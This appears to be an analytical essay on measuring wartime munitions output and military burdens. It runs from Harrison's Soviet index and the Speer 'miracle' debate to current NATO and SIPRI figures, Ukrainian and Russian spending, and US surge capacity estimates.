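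The naval series shows how badly a weight can distort an index. Soviet yards completed 41 warships of the main classes in 1941 and only 4 in 1944, although the navy still took about 7 per cent of munitions spending. If we measure naval output by ships completed and set 1944 at 100, the figure for 1941 is 1,025. With a 7 per cent weight, that contributes about 75 points to the total. Harrison's index for all Soviet munitions in 1941 is only 38. Counting ships would raise it to about 108, and Soviet output would appear to have fallen during the war. Much of the naval money in 1944 must have gone on guns, ammunition and other supplies, so Harrison measured naval output by spending.

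The new index has weaknesses too. Harrison had to estimate 24 of the 80 observations for 1940 to 1944, and he guessed some prices, for example by valuing a mortar at twice the price of a machine pistol. He also did not know how the money for artillery was divided between guns and ammunition, so he assumed a ratio of two to three. Very different ratios change the figure for 1942 by up to 6 per cent and the figures for other years by 2 per cent or less.

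B. V. Sokolov, a Soviet historian, raised a deeper objection, that factories had exaggerated their output. He estimated Soviet losses from production, imports and changes in stocks, and doubted the production data because the results were often two or three times German losses. Harrison replies that military inspectors had worked in the defence factories since 1939, and that industry reported its failures openly. In December 1941, for example, it reported that aircraft output had fallen to two-fifths of the target. This is a good argument against wholesale invention, but some padding is still possible. Padding would distort the growth rate only if its extent changed over time, because exaggerating every year's output by a constant percentage leaves the growth rate the same.

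### Goldsmith's comparison of the belligerents

National indices can't show which country produced more. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the American War Production Board, valued every major belligerent's combat munitions at 1944 American prices. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) reprints his results. For 1944 they are $42 billion for the United States, $17 billion for Germany, $16 billion for the Soviet Union, $11 billion for Britain, $6 billion for Japan and $1.5 billion for Canada. The four Allies made about three times as much as Germany and Japan combined.

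A single list of American prices makes this comparison possible, but a German or Soviet list could give different proportions, because American prices are relatively low for whatever American factories had learned to mass-produce. Goldsmith's Soviet figures deserve particular caution, because the Soviet government released hardly any detailed production data until the 1960s.

In his paper on Soviet munitions, Harrison kept only Goldsmith's rough proportions for 1944 and used each country's own index to work back to earlier years. The two methods agree closely for Germany but disagree for the United States and the Soviet Union.

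| Country | Growth from 1941 to 1944, Goldsmith | Growth from 1941 to 1944, national indices |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.3 times | 6.7 times |
| Germany | 2.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Soviet Union | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Britain | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |

The disagreement changes how the countries compare in 1941. Goldsmith estimated Soviet output that year at $8.5 billion, well ahead of Germany at $6 billion and the United States at $4.5 billion. In Harrison's linked series, all four countries were about level in 1941, each producing 13 to 15 per cent of what the United States produced in 1944. Harrison's series is probably better for the Soviet Union because it uses physical counts that Goldsmith lacked. But it relies on approximate levels for 1944, and an error in one country's level carries back into every earlier year.

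### The German index and the Speer "miracle"

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. His department kept its own index of armaments output, which the statistician Rolf Wagenführ published after the war. The index rose from 100 at the start of 1942 to 177 a year later, 225 at the start of 1944 and 300 in the middle of that year. Employment in German arms production rose by only about 30 per cent over the same period, so output per worker appeared to have more than doubled while Allied bombing was getting heavier. Many observers called this a miracle and gave Speer the credit.

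Their explanation was that Speer made the factories more efficient. He reduced the number of weapon types and the frequency of design changes, stopped polishing and lacquering that did not make weapons more destructive, and made firms share technical knowledge. In May 1942 the government also ordered a general move to fixed-price contracts. Under the older cost-plus contracts, a firm received its costs plus a percentage of them, so cutting costs reduced its profit. In 1946 the economist Nicholas Kaldor called Speer's administration the one great success of the German war economy.

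The index weights output mostly by 1943 prices and measures aircraft by their physical weight. In *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) first criticize how the index was built, objecting mainly to its reference date and coverage. Speer's staff deliberately chose January and February 1942, when output was comparatively low, as the reference period and began the series there, which hid the large increase between 1938 and 1940. The index also includes arms made in occupied countries, so dividing it by the number of workers inside Germany overstates productivity. In occupied Poland, output for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. Aircraft that workshops had only repaired are counted too.

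The annual German figures that Harrison reprints go back to 1938, so they allow us to move the starting point.

| Year | Output, 1941 = 100 | Output, 1938 = 100 | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 46 | 100 | |
| 1939 | 57 | 125 | 1.25 |
| 1940 | 100 | 219 | 1.75 |
| 1941 | 100 | 219 | 1.00 |
| 1942 | 146 | 319 | 1.46 |
| 1943 | 229 | 500 | 1.57 |
| 1944 | 286 | 625 | 1.25 |

The fastest growth in the table came in 1940, two years before Speer took office. Output grew by a factor of 2.2 between 1938 and 1940 and by a factor of 2.0 between 1942 and 1944. A chart that starts in 1941 or 1942 omits the earlier rise, so growth seems to begin with Speer. Even a chart that starts in 1938 can make the earlier rise look smaller than the later one if its scale is in index points, because the earlier rise covers 119 points and the later one 306.

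With January and February 1942 at 100, Wagenführ's figures for different dates in 1944 suggest an average of about 270 for that year. Output in 1941 was 35 per cent of output in 1944, so the 1941 average was about 95. On this rough estimate, output in the two base months was close to normal for the year before, and using the average of 1940 or 1941 as the base would have left the apparent miracle about the same size. The increase looked like a miracle because the series started at the end of a long standstill and left out the growth before it.

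Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, reaches a similar view by a different method. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage growth, he sees little change in the growth rate of output in 1942. In his reading, Speer's reforms at most returned output to the rising trend of late 1939 to late 1940, after the stagnation of 1941.

He also fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to war production in five cases, with output y at time t given by

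y = k / (1 + e^(a + b × t)).

Here k is the ceiling that output approaches, a fixes the position of the curve in time, and b sets its steepness. For the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in both world wars, the estimated ceiling is 3 to 8 per cent above the actual peak. For Germany it is 569 times the peak, which is not a credible forecast. A logistic curve that far below its ceiling grows at a nearly constant rate, so the best fit for Germany is close to steady exponential growth from 1939 to 1944, at the rate of about 41 per cent a year implied by b. This evidence is only suggestive, because a smooth curve can hide a sudden change and two of the three German parameters are not statistically significant. Harrison also had to link a series for weapons and ammunition to Wagenführ's broader index at the start of 1942, exactly when the supposed break occurs.

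#### Investment and learning before 1942

If growth was continuous, its causes should be visible before Speer. Budraß and colleagues looked for them in the annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the German aircraft industry. Before 1941, the firms' plant and equipment grew by an average of 18 per cent a year and their blue-collar workforce by 25 per cent. After 1941, these rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent. The supposed turning point in contracts also came early in this industry, when the aviation ministry switched to fixed prices in 1937.

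Productivity followed the same pattern. Value added per worker rose 17 per cent a year in 1938 and 1939, 9 per cent in 1940, 6 per cent in 1941, and less than 4 per cent a year in 1942 and 1943. Budraß and colleagues attribute the early gains mainly to learning during long production runs of a few types, especially the Ju 88 bomber. Three firms needed an average of 100,000 hours to build each Ju 88 in October 1939 and about 15,300 in August 1941. By the time Speer arrived, the factories already had the plant and experience to produce in volume.

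Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2009) stress that investment was especially high early in the war. Adam Tooze, who reassessed the German output data in "No Room for Miracles" (2005), rejects both usual explanations for low early output: that Hitler planned for short wars that needed few weapons, and that Germany wasted an economic opportunity. If he is right, Speer did not inherit a large idle reserve that better management could quickly put to use.

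Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, extend the argument to the whole armaments industry. In their revised series for output and productivity, the trend does not break in 1942. The unusual year is 1941, when both domestic output and output per worker fell. They suggest that firms lost time moving work to outside suppliers and installing new equipment. They call the armaments miracle a statistical construct that Speer and his statisticians produced by manipulation.

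#### What remains of the older reading

German output rose a great deal under Speer, as Budraß and colleagues say. The table above shows some acceleration if we divide it at 1941, since growth averaged 30 per cent a year in the three years before and 42 per cent in the three years after. Removing repairs and foreign output would narrow this gap, and may close it.

The new series do not simply invalidate the evidence of Richard Overy, the best-known modern advocate of the view that German industry was inefficient early in the war. Between 1939 and 1941 the aircraft industry's workforce grew by 50 per cent, but its output of finished aircraft grew by only 15 per cent. According to figures that Harrison reprints, productivity in munitions as a whole fell to 76 per cent of its 1939 level in 1941, returned to the 1939 level in 1942 and reached at least 160 per cent of it in 1944. Recovery from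 a bad year can't account for the rise after 1942, though output from occupied countries may account for some of it.

The aircraft audits also understate productivity growth under Speer, after 1941. They measure value added at current prices, and the state kept cutting the prices it paid, which held down value added even when workers built more aircraft. At Junkers, the largest of the firms, the cost of a Ju 88 fell by a third between the accounting years 1940/41 and 1942/43. By the end of 1942/43 Junkers needed only about 7,000 hours to build one, less than half the three-firm average of August 1941. That average included two smaller and less efficient firms, so the comparison overstates the improvement, but it is still hard to reconcile with productivity growth of under 4 per cent a year.

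Aircraft are also a poor test of Speer's methods, because the aviation ministry kept control of aircraft production until March 1944. Continuity in aircraft production is therefore weak evidence about what he achieved with tanks or ammunition. But the aircraft index rose in much the same way as the total, which weakens Speer's claim to the "miracle", because a large part of it took place in an industry he did not yet run. His most dramatic simplification, the cut in the number of aircraft types from 42 to 5, came in early 1944, after most of the increase in output.

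The sudden transformation of 1942 therefore seems to result from the choice of starting date, though how much Speer contributed remains an open question, especially outside aircraft. That choice makes a large difference to anyone seeking a precedent for rapid mobilization, because German output doubled about every 19 months from the start of 1942 to the middle of 1944, but about every 27 months from 1938 to 1944.

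## Measuring the share of the economy that goes to war

A munitions index shows how fast a country's arms output grew, but not how much of the economy that output absorbed. Historians measure this with the military burden, which is military spending divided by national income. Harrison's two comparisons of the great powers give figures for the American burden in 1944 that range from 40 to 54 per cent. The figures differ because they measure slightly different things, not because any of them is mistaken.

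### What counts as war spending

The numerator can be either the money a government pays out or the resources its forces use. A gift of tanks costs the recipient's treasury nothing but adds to what its army uses, so the two measures can differ a lot within an alliance. They can also differ in timing, because governments pay for many weapons only on delivery.

Some payments in a military budget buy no current fighting power. If two countries have identical armies but only one pays retired soldiers' pensions from its military budget, that country will report a higher military burden.

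Factories are harder to classify. If a government builds a shell factory out of its military budget, the cost goes into the numerator at once. If a private firm builds the same factory with its own money, the national accounts record business investment, and the cost enters the military budget only gradually, through the price of the shells. The burden can therefore understate a mobilization in its early stages, when construction is heaviest. Spending on plant may also produce no weapons. Harrison notes that Britain and the United States both built some defence plants that they could not run for lack of workers or materials, although he doubts that this was typical of Britain.

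### What to divide it by

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced inside a country. Gross national product (GNP) adds the income the country's residents earn abroad and subtracts the income foreigners earn inside the country. Net national product is GNP minus depreciation, the wear on buildings and machines. Each can be measured at market prices, which include indirect taxes such as sales taxes, or at factor cost, which excludes them.

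Suppose GNP at market prices is 100, depreciation is 12 and indirect taxes are 10. Net product at factor cost is then 78. War spending of 42 is 42 per cent of GNP but 54 per cent of net product. These proportions are close to the American ones in 1944, so the choice of denominator alone could change the measured American burden by 12 percentage points.

The historian Berenice Carroll made this mistake in *Design for Total War* (1968). She concluded that Britain devoted 64 per cent of its national income to the war in 1942, while the United States never exceeded 42 per cent. Harrison found that she had divided British spending by net product at factor cost and American spending by GNP at market prices. For Britain, she had also counted repayments of pre-war defence loans as spending and compared fiscal-year spending with calendar-year income. On a uniform basis and with newer estimates of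 British income, the peaks are 57 per cent for Britain and 54 per cent for the United States, which reduces the gap from 22 points to 3.

Net product is the better denominator for a long war, because a country that never replaces its machines will eventually produce less. Gross product is a better guide to what a government could divert for a year or two by letting machines wear out.

### Harrison's two measures

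Another problem is that Lend-Lease equipment was counted twice. When the United States sent a tank to Britain, American accounts recorded it as national security spending rather than as an export, and British accounts recorded it as British war spending.

Harrison deals with this by calculating two burdens. National utilization counts the resources that a country's own war effort used, wherever they came from. Domestic finance counts the resources that the country itself supplied to the war, whoever used them. Let M be reported military spending, Y net national product and N net imports. For Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany,

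utilization = M / Y, and domestic finance = (M − N) / Y.

The United States was a net exporter, and its reported spending already included what it gave away. If X is its net exports, utilization is (M − X) / Y and domestic finance is M / Y.

| Per cent of net national product | Utilization, 1942 | Domestic finance, 1942 | Utilization, 1943 | Domestic finance, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36 | 40 | 47 | 53 |
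| Britain | 54 | 43 | 57 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 75 | 66 | 76 | 58 |
| Germany | 69 | 52 | 76 | 60 |

In 1943 the United States ranks last of the four by utilization but above Britain by domestic finance, so the common view that Americans made the smallest economic effort depends on how we count the goods they gave away. Each country's utilization in 1943 is higher than the burden Harrison later reported, which ranged from 42 per cent for the United States to 70 per cent for Germany. The later figures are lower partly because he divided American, Soviet and German spending by gross product, and he had also changed his Soviet estimates.

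Foreign supplies mattered even more to the Soviet Union. Its net imports rose from 9 per cent of national income in 1942 to 18 per cent in 1943, so domestic finance fell by 8 points while utilization hardly changed. Harrison thinks the Soviet economy could not have kept up its 1942 domestic effort for more than a year.

Germany took its net imports from conquered countries. According to Harrison, it extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime national products of France, the Netherlands and Norway. On his GDP estimates for 1943, what it took from France alone was worth 8 to 10 per cent of Germany's own GDP. Counting only domestically financed war spending excludes these transfers, but not the output of forced labour. Germany held about 7.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war by 1944, and what they produced there counts as German output. The 60 per cent figure therefore overstates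 what Germans themselves gave up.

Domestic finance also treats all net imports as help with the war, which is a weakness. In 1938 Britain's utilization was 7 per cent and its domestic finance only 2 per cent, although nobody was subsidizing British rearmament. The gap arose because Britain imported more than it exported, and paid for part of the difference with income from overseas investments. If we deduct only the increase in net imports since 1938, British domestic finance in 1943 comes to about 52 per cent, almost the same as the American figure. I would not put much weight on how this measure ranks the two countries.

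### Current and constant prices

The burden at current prices divides this year's military spending by this year's national income. The burden at constant prices values both at the prices of a single base year. The two are related by

current burden = constant burden × (military price index / price index for all output),

with both indices set to 1 in the base year. If weapons become cheaper relative to other goods, the current burden will fall even if the army receives just as much.

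Suppose an economy devotes 60 of every 100 units of output to the military at pre-war prices. Military prices then fall by 30 per cent while civilian prices double. At current prices, military spending is 60 × 0.7 = 42 and civilian spending is 40 × 2 = 80. The burden therefore falls from 60 per cent to 42/122, or 34 per cent, although no soldier or worker has changed jobs.

In the Soviet Union, weapons became cheaper while food prices rose. Harrison says the nominal burden fell far below the burden at pre-war prices, so he uses constant prices for the Soviet Union. For Germany, choosing current or constant prices changes the burden by at most one percentage point. He infers that the choice would also make little difference for Britain, because the prices of consumer goods and other goods rose at nearly the same rate.

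The United States had the best-documented war economy of the period, but estimates of its burden in 1944 still differ by about five percentage points. The burden was 42 per cent at current prices and 45 per cent at 1958 prices, but an estimate at 1939 prices that Harrison cites puts it at 40 per cent. Some of this gap may come from different price indices rather than the base year.

Current prices better show what a government was willing to pay at the time, but constant prices are better for measuring the speed of mobilization, because at current prices a change in relative prices can look like a shift of resources.

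### A high share of a shrinking economy

A burden can rise because military spending grows or because the economy shrinks. Consider two invented countries, with all values at constant prices.

| | Country A, before | Country A, after | Country B, before | Country B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 150 | 100 | 80 |
| War spending | 2 | 60 | 15 | 48 |
| Everything else | 98 | 90 | 85 | 32 |
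| Military burden | 2% | 40% | 15% | 60% |

Country B is more mobilized by the end, and its burden has risen by 45 points, compared with 38 for Country A. But A spends more on the war, and its war spending has grown 30-fold, compared with 3.2-fold for B. If both changes took three years, war spending multiplied by 3.1 each year in A and by 1.5 in B. Civilian output has fallen by more than three-fifths in B and by less than a tenth in A.

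The growth factor of war spending equals that of the burden multiplied by that of GDP, which gives 20 × 1.5 = 30 for A and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for B. The burden therefore measures effort, and calculating speed also requires the path of GDP. The same is true of any share of GDP, including the share spent on AI investment.

The war economies of the 1940s differed in much the same way. Harrison compares the largest rise in each country's burden over any two years. By this measure, the Soviet Union ranks first and the United States fourth of six. Multiplying his burdens by his GDP estimates changes the order.

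| | Military burden | Rise in points | Change in GDP | Growth in war spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1940 to 1942 | 17% to 61% | 44 | −34% | 2.4 times |
| Britain, 1939 to 1941 | 15% to 53% | 38 | +20% | 4.2 times |
| United States, 1941 to 1943 | 11% to 43% | 32 | +28% | 5.0 times |
| Germany, 1939 to 1941 | 23% to 52% | 29 | +7% | 2.4 times |

The calculation is rough because the burdens and the GDP figures use different price bases. It also makes growth look larger for countries that started from a low level. Even so, Soviet and German war spending grew by the same factor, although the Soviet burden rose by 15 points more. If Soviet GDP had stayed at its 1940 level, war spending in 1942 would have been about 40 per cent of GDP, so roughly half of the record 44-point rise in the Soviet burden came from the collapse of the economy after the German invasion.

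A falling share can also wrongly suggest demobilization. Soviet war spending rose slightly in 1944, but GDP grew by almost a fifth, so war spending's share of GDP dropped from 61 per cent in 1943 to 53 per cent in 1944.

Growth also affects how much a mobilization takes from civilians. Harrison estimates that rising national income covered about two-thirds of the increase in domestically financed war outlays in the United States and just over half in Britain. In Germany it covered at most a third of the increase in military spending. A country with idle workers and factories can arm partly by putting them to work, while one at full employment has to take resources from civilians.

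### Is wartime GDP meaningful?

All these ratios rest on the assumption that national income means about the same in war as in peace. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of American national accounting, questioned that assumption in *National Product in Wartime* (1945). The economic historian Robert Higgs took the argument further in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), where he disputed the belief that the war made Americans better off.

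Part of their objection concerns prices. National accounts add unlike goods together at market prices, which assumes that prices reflect what the goods are worth to buyers or what they cost to make. During the war, the American government controlled consumer prices, rationed many goods and was the main buyer of weapons. Price controls can hide inflation, because shortages and declining quality don't show up in the official price. If the official index rises by 5 per cent when the true increase is 15 per cent, real consumption will look about a tenth higher than it is. Higgs argued that American consumption per person fell after 1941 and recovered only when the war was over.

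The rest of the objection is that weapons do not belong in national product at all. Kuznets's peacetime definition counts only goods that satisfy people's wants or add to useful capital, and a bomb does neither. On this view, most military spending is a cost of keeping society safe rather than part of what society produces. Excluding war spending can turn measured growth into decline. Country A's GDP rose by half, but its product without war spending fell from 98 to 90.

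The argument about weapons is a convincing objection to using wartime GDP to measure living standards, but a much weaker objection to the military burden. The burden is supposed to measure the resources used for war, and a bomber takes aluminium and labour whether or not it makes anyone better off. The denominator has to include war output for the ratio to be a share.

Distorted prices are a more serious problem for the burden, though the error partly cancels because military spending is also part of GDP. Suppose Country A paid 20 per cent too much for everything its military bought. Correcting the prices would lower war spending from 60 to 50, GDP from 150 to 140, and the burden from 40 per cent to 36 per cent.

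Measuring mobilization by counting workers avoids the use of prices. By Harrison's figures, the armed forces and war-related industries employed 9 per cent of the American working population in 1940 and 35 per cent in 1943. This confirms a large shift, but the 1943 share is well below the 53 per cent of national income that the United States was supplying to the war. In Britain the two shares were almost equal, at 45 per cent of the working population and 47 per cent of national income.

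Harrison attributes the low American share of workers to the high productivity of American defence plants, provided the relative prices of military and civilian goods changed little. Overpriced munitions would produce the same gap between the shares of workers and income, so the figures can't show which explanation is right. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since a broader count of war jobs gives 40 per cent by June 1944. Harrison also writes that American household consumption continued to rise during the war, but that does not rebut Higgs if it rests on the price indices he disputes. The speed of the American build-up can be measured more reliably than its share of income, because counts of aircraft and ships do not depend on prices.

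### What NATO and SIPRI count

Comparisons of military burdens today rely mainly on figures from NATO and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both include pay, pensions, equipment and military research, and exclude civil defence. They differ mainly on military aid. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* assigns it to the donor, including the cost of replacing donated equipment, but leaves out the value of the donated stocks. NATO also assigns aid between allies to the donor, but its members can count aid to a partner country such as Ukraine only if it goes through eligible NATO-managed trust funds, which excludes direct military aid.

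The way military aid is counted can have a large effect on a year's spending figures. According to SIPRI (2026), American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in real terms in 2025, mainly because of a sharp drop in financial military aid to other countries. The decline is therefore a poor measure of the resources going to America's own forces. Between 2022 and 2025 Congress allocated $127 billion to the Department of Defense for support related to Ukraine, but the government had spent only $65.1 billion of it by the end of 2025. Counting spending instead of allocations therefore lowers the total by almost half.

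Spending figures can also be confusing because they use different years' prices. NATO's European members and Canada spent over $90 billion more in 2025 than in 2024 at 2021 prices, or close to $139 billion more in nominal terms. Airforce Technology (2026) reports NATO's figure for American spending in 2025 as $838 billion, while SIPRI's is $954 billion. NATO uses 2021 prices and SIPRI uses 2025 prices, which probably explains most of the gap.

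In 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related purposes by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent must go to core defence, and up to 1.5 per cent to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and strengthening the defence industry. Investment in arms factories can thus count towards the target without being core military spending. SIPRI warns that the loose boundary encourages creative accounting, and cites Italy's reported attempt to include a bridge to Sicily. Estimates of core spending already differ for unexplained reasons. NATO's estimate for Canada in 2025 is $5 billion higher than SIPRI's $37.5 billion, and NATO has not published what the extra money covers.

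### Military burdens in 2025 and 2026

SIPRI gives these figures for 2025, with estimates for every country except the United States.

| Country | Military spending, $ billion | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 3.1% |
| China | 336 | 1.7% |
| Russia | 190 | 7.5% |
| Ukraine | 84 | 40% |

The share of its economy that Ukraine spends on its military is close to the American share in 1943. Russia's share is less than a fifth of Ukraine's, but Russia spent more than twice as much in total because its economy is about twelve times as large at market exchange rates.

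Ukraine also shows why Harrison's two measures are still useful. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 29/2025* (2025), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, puts Ukrainian military spending at about $65 billion a year, or 35 per cent of GDP. This figure excludes military aid worth roughly $60 billion in 2024. Including the aid raises the burden to about 67 per cent, which corresponds to utilization. Foreign partners also supported Ukraine's state budget with about $47 billion in 2024, judging from SIPRI's figures. Subtracting that from the $65 billion leaves about 10 per cent of GDP, which roughly corresponds to domestic finance.

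These percentages are approximate. Budget support also helps to pay for civilian services, so subtracting all of it from military spending is an extreme assumption. Western weapons are valued at Western prices, which makes them look large relative to Ukrainian GDP. But the range from 10 to 67 per cent is far wider than the equivalent gap for Britain in 1943, so an author who quotes only one figure should say which one. In 2025 budget support rose to $52.2 billion, but Ukraine's own military spending rose faster, so the lower figure increased to about 15 per cent.

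#### Hidden spending in Russia and China

Russia publishes less about its military budget each year. SIPRI estimates that the classified share of the National Defence budget rose from 73 per cent in 2024 to about 79 per cent in 2025. Analysts must also decide which spending counts as military, since the war raises social spending too. Cooper (2026), in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, puts Russian military spending in 2025 at about 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5 per cent of GDP. That spending grew by about 6 per cent in real terms in 2025, down from 38 per cent in 2024.

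The slowdown ended in early 2026, when first-quarter spending was 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026* (Kluge, 2026). Kluge estimates the 2025 burden at 7.8 per cent and notes that the government had planned to cut it to 6.2 per cent in 2026. The first-quarter figure is uncertain because 38 per cent of all federal spending in that quarter was classified, and Kluge assumes, from the budget law, that 85 per cent of the classified money went to the military. If the true proportion were 75 or 95 per cent, his total for the quarter would change by about 8 per cent. That would not cancel the increase unless the proportion had changed sharply since 2025.

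*Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin's budget plans* (Kluge, 2026) reports that Russia's military spending in the first half of the year was 10.7 trillion roubles, or 4.7 per cent of projected GDP for the whole year. At that pace, full-year spending would exceed 9 per cent of GDP, a post-Soviet record. But spending fell from about 2.5 per cent of annual GDP in the first quarter to about 2.2 per cent in the second, so doubling the half-year figure may be too simple. The 30 per cent increase is also in roubles and not adjusted for inflation.

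China's military spending is hard to measure because some of it falls outside the official defence budget. SIPRI adds items such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police, part of the coast guard, payments to retired soldiers and military research funded elsewhere. Its totals for recent years are mostly about 1.4 times the official budget. Research is the least certain item. SIPRI, which calls such estimates "educated guesswork", takes the part of the government's science budget that goes to agencies publishing no annual reports and assumes that 90 per cent of it is military.

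This uncertainty matters for comparisons of military power, but it is too small to make China's economy count as mobilized. SIPRI's estimate of 1.7 per cent of GDP implies an official budget of about 1.2 per cent. Even if true spending were twice the official budget, it would be only about 2.4 per cent of GDP, well below the American figure.

### What a military budget can buy

Calculating a country's military burden, its military spending as a share of GDP, doesn't require an exchange rate because both figures are in the same currency. To compare what two countries' military spending buys, SIPRI converts it at market exchange rates, which it acknowledges do not always reflect differences in price levels. A dollar's worth of yuan may hire far more soldiers in China than a dollar does in the United States.

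The usual remedy is purchasing-power parity (PPP), an exchange rate based on what money buys across the whole economy. But armies do not buy the same things as households. Peter Robertson's *The Real Military Balance* (2022) develops military PPP rates, which combine separate cost comparisons for personnel, operations and equipment, weighted by how each country divides its military budget.

Suppose a country spends $100 billion on its military at market exchange rates, with $40 billion going to personnel, $30 billion to operations and $30 billion to equipment. Its personnel cost a quarter as much as they would at American prices, its operations half as much and its equipment three-quarters as much. The same resources would therefore cost 40/0.25 + 30/0.5 + 30/0.75 = $260 billion at American prices. If prices across the country's whole economy are half the American level, converting the budget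 at ordinary PPP would give only $200 billion.

The adjustment can also change the burden. If this country's GDP is $2,000 billion at market rates, its burden is 5 per cent. At American prices, its GDP is $4,000 billion and its military spending is $260 billion, so its burden is 6.5 per cent. The burden rises because, relative to American prices, the country's military resources are cheaper than its goods and services in general.

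Most of the adjustment in this example comes from soldiers, whose estimated value rises from $40 billion to $160 billion. That increase is debatable because it treats a soldier in one country as equivalent to a soldier in the other. Equipment prices are also hard to compare because many weapons have no open market.

The combined figure can mislead about how well an army is equipped, as spending in the Second World War shows. In 1943 the Soviet Union spent 3.3 roubles on munitions for every rouble of military pay, and the United States spent 3.0 dollars per dollar of pay. But Harrison calculates that, at American prices, Soviet industry produced $1,300 of munitions per member of the armed forces, compared with $4,200 in the United States. The spending ratios were similar because Soviet weapons were expensive in roubles and conscripts' pay was low. For a claim about weapons production, the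 relevant part of the invented budget is the equipment, which the adjustment raises only from $30 billion to $40 billion.

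## Estimating capacity before and during a mobilization

A government cannot buy more weapons than factories can make, whatever its military budget, so an estimate of how fast output could rise has to start with existing factories. American officials survey factories about how much they could produce and list production rates for each weapon in the defence budget. Analysts combine those rates with inventory figures to estimate how long industry would take to replace the weapons the armed forces own. All three measures leave out factories that don't yet exist, so they describe only a surge in output from existing ones. A government with several years to build can far exceed these estimates, but one that needs more output within months may fall well short of them.

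### The Census Bureau's survey of plants

Every quarter the US Census Bureau surveys about 7,500 plants for the Federal Reserve and the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces. Managers report the market value of what their plant made that quarter on the bureau's form, *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2017). They also estimate the value of the plant's production at "full production capability" and "as if it had been operating under national emergency conditions for the quarter". The bureau's *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2022) set out different assumptions for the two estimates.

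| | Full production | National emergency production |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | In place and ready to operate | All machinery in place, even if it needs extensive reconditioning |
| Hours | Shifts and overtime that are sustainable in normal conditions | As close to 168 hours a week as possible |
| Products | Same mix as in the quarter | Mix can change |
| Labour and materials | Fully available | Fully available to the plant and its suppliers |
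| Outside contractors | Normal share of the work | More than the normal share |

Emergency capacity is the output that existing plant could sustain for a year or more with round-the-clock staffing. When managers estimate it, they assume that they can sell everything they make.

The Bureau divides actual output by each estimate to get two utilization rates, which it publishes for 93 groups of industries. Suppose a plant made $60 million of goods and could have made $80 million at full production and $150 million in an emergency. Its full rate is 75 per cent and its emergency rate is 40 per cent. Dividing 1 by the emergency rate gives the largest increase the manager considers possible, here 2.5-fold.

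Managers also say how quickly they could reach emergency output if the government gave them priority, including the time to hire and train workers. They choose from less than 3 months, 3 to 6 months, 7 to 12 months, and more than a year. Their answers are in effect estimates of the decision-to-output lag, but the Bureau does not include them in its list of main published statistics.

The figures have several weaknesses. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology*, only 40 to 45 per cent of plants respond, and the Bureau does not fill in values for the rest. The Department of Defense stopped funding the survey in 2007, and the Bureau dropped the emergency question until the department showed interest again in 2009. The estimates are also in dollars, so a plant can raise its emergency figure by assuming it would make more expensive goods. The Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity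 Utilization FAQs* tell plants with a changing product mix to base their estimates on their most expensive product, but the survey's instructions tell them to add up the value of all their products.

The best-known utilization rate comes from the Federal Reserve, which uses the Census survey as a benchmark. FRED's *Capacity Utilization* (2026) puts it at 75.8 per cent for manufacturing in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve reports 76.9 per cent in September for industry as a whole, including mining and utilities. Its definition of capacity assumes a realistic work schedule, so the rate is close to the Census Bureau's full rate, not an emergency rate.

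Raising manufacturers' capacity utilization from 75.8 per cent to 85.5 per cent, its high point in 1988 and 1989, would increase output by 13 per cent. Reaching 100 per cent would increase output by 32 per cent, but utilization was well below that even at its high point. The Federal Reserve (2025) makes a similar comparison with past rates when it estimates spare capacity. Emergency capacity should allow a larger increase, because plants would add shifts and bring old machines back into use.

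### Production rates in weapons budgets

American procurement budgets list three production rates for many weapons. The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest that keeps the production line open and its suppliers responsive. The economical rate, known as "1-8-5", is the most efficient rate with one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The maximum rate is the most a contractor could make with its existing plant and the tooling it has already planned.

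The ratio of a production line's maximum rate to its economical rate measures how far it can surge. For the Apache attack helicopter, the economical rate is 98 a year and the maximum is 144, a ratio of about 1.5. Going from a 40-hour week to working around the clock would multiply the hours by 4.2, so something other than working time must limit production. Cancian and colleagues attribute such gaps to constraints on facilities and tooling.

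They also found many errors in the budget documents. Some programme offices seem to have tripled the economical rate without checking whether the factory could achieve it. The office for a GPS satellite entered annual rates as monthly ones, which implied a maximum of 48 large satellites a year instead of four. An entry for a Marine Corps radar listed four manufacturers that turned out to share one production line, and correcting this cut the maximum rate by almost three-quarters.

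One of their objections goes too far. The hours in a week would just allow an Army trailer's maximum production rate to be four times its economical rate, however implausible that may be in practice. They call this impossible because a day has only three shifts, but the economical rate also leaves the factory idle at weekends.

### The time to replace an inventory

Cancian and colleagues used these rates to calculate how long industry would take to replace every weapon of a given type. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the results in 2020 and 2021. If I is the inventory, E the economical rate, M the maximum rate and L the lead time in years before output can rise, the replacement time is

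T = L + (I − L × E) / M.

The factory works at the economical rate during the lead time, then makes the remaining weapons at the maximum rate. For the Apache, the planned inventory is 639 and the lead time is one year. The factory makes 98 helicopters in the first year and the other 541 in about 3.8 years, for a total of 4.8 years. At the economical rate alone, replacement would take 6.5 years.

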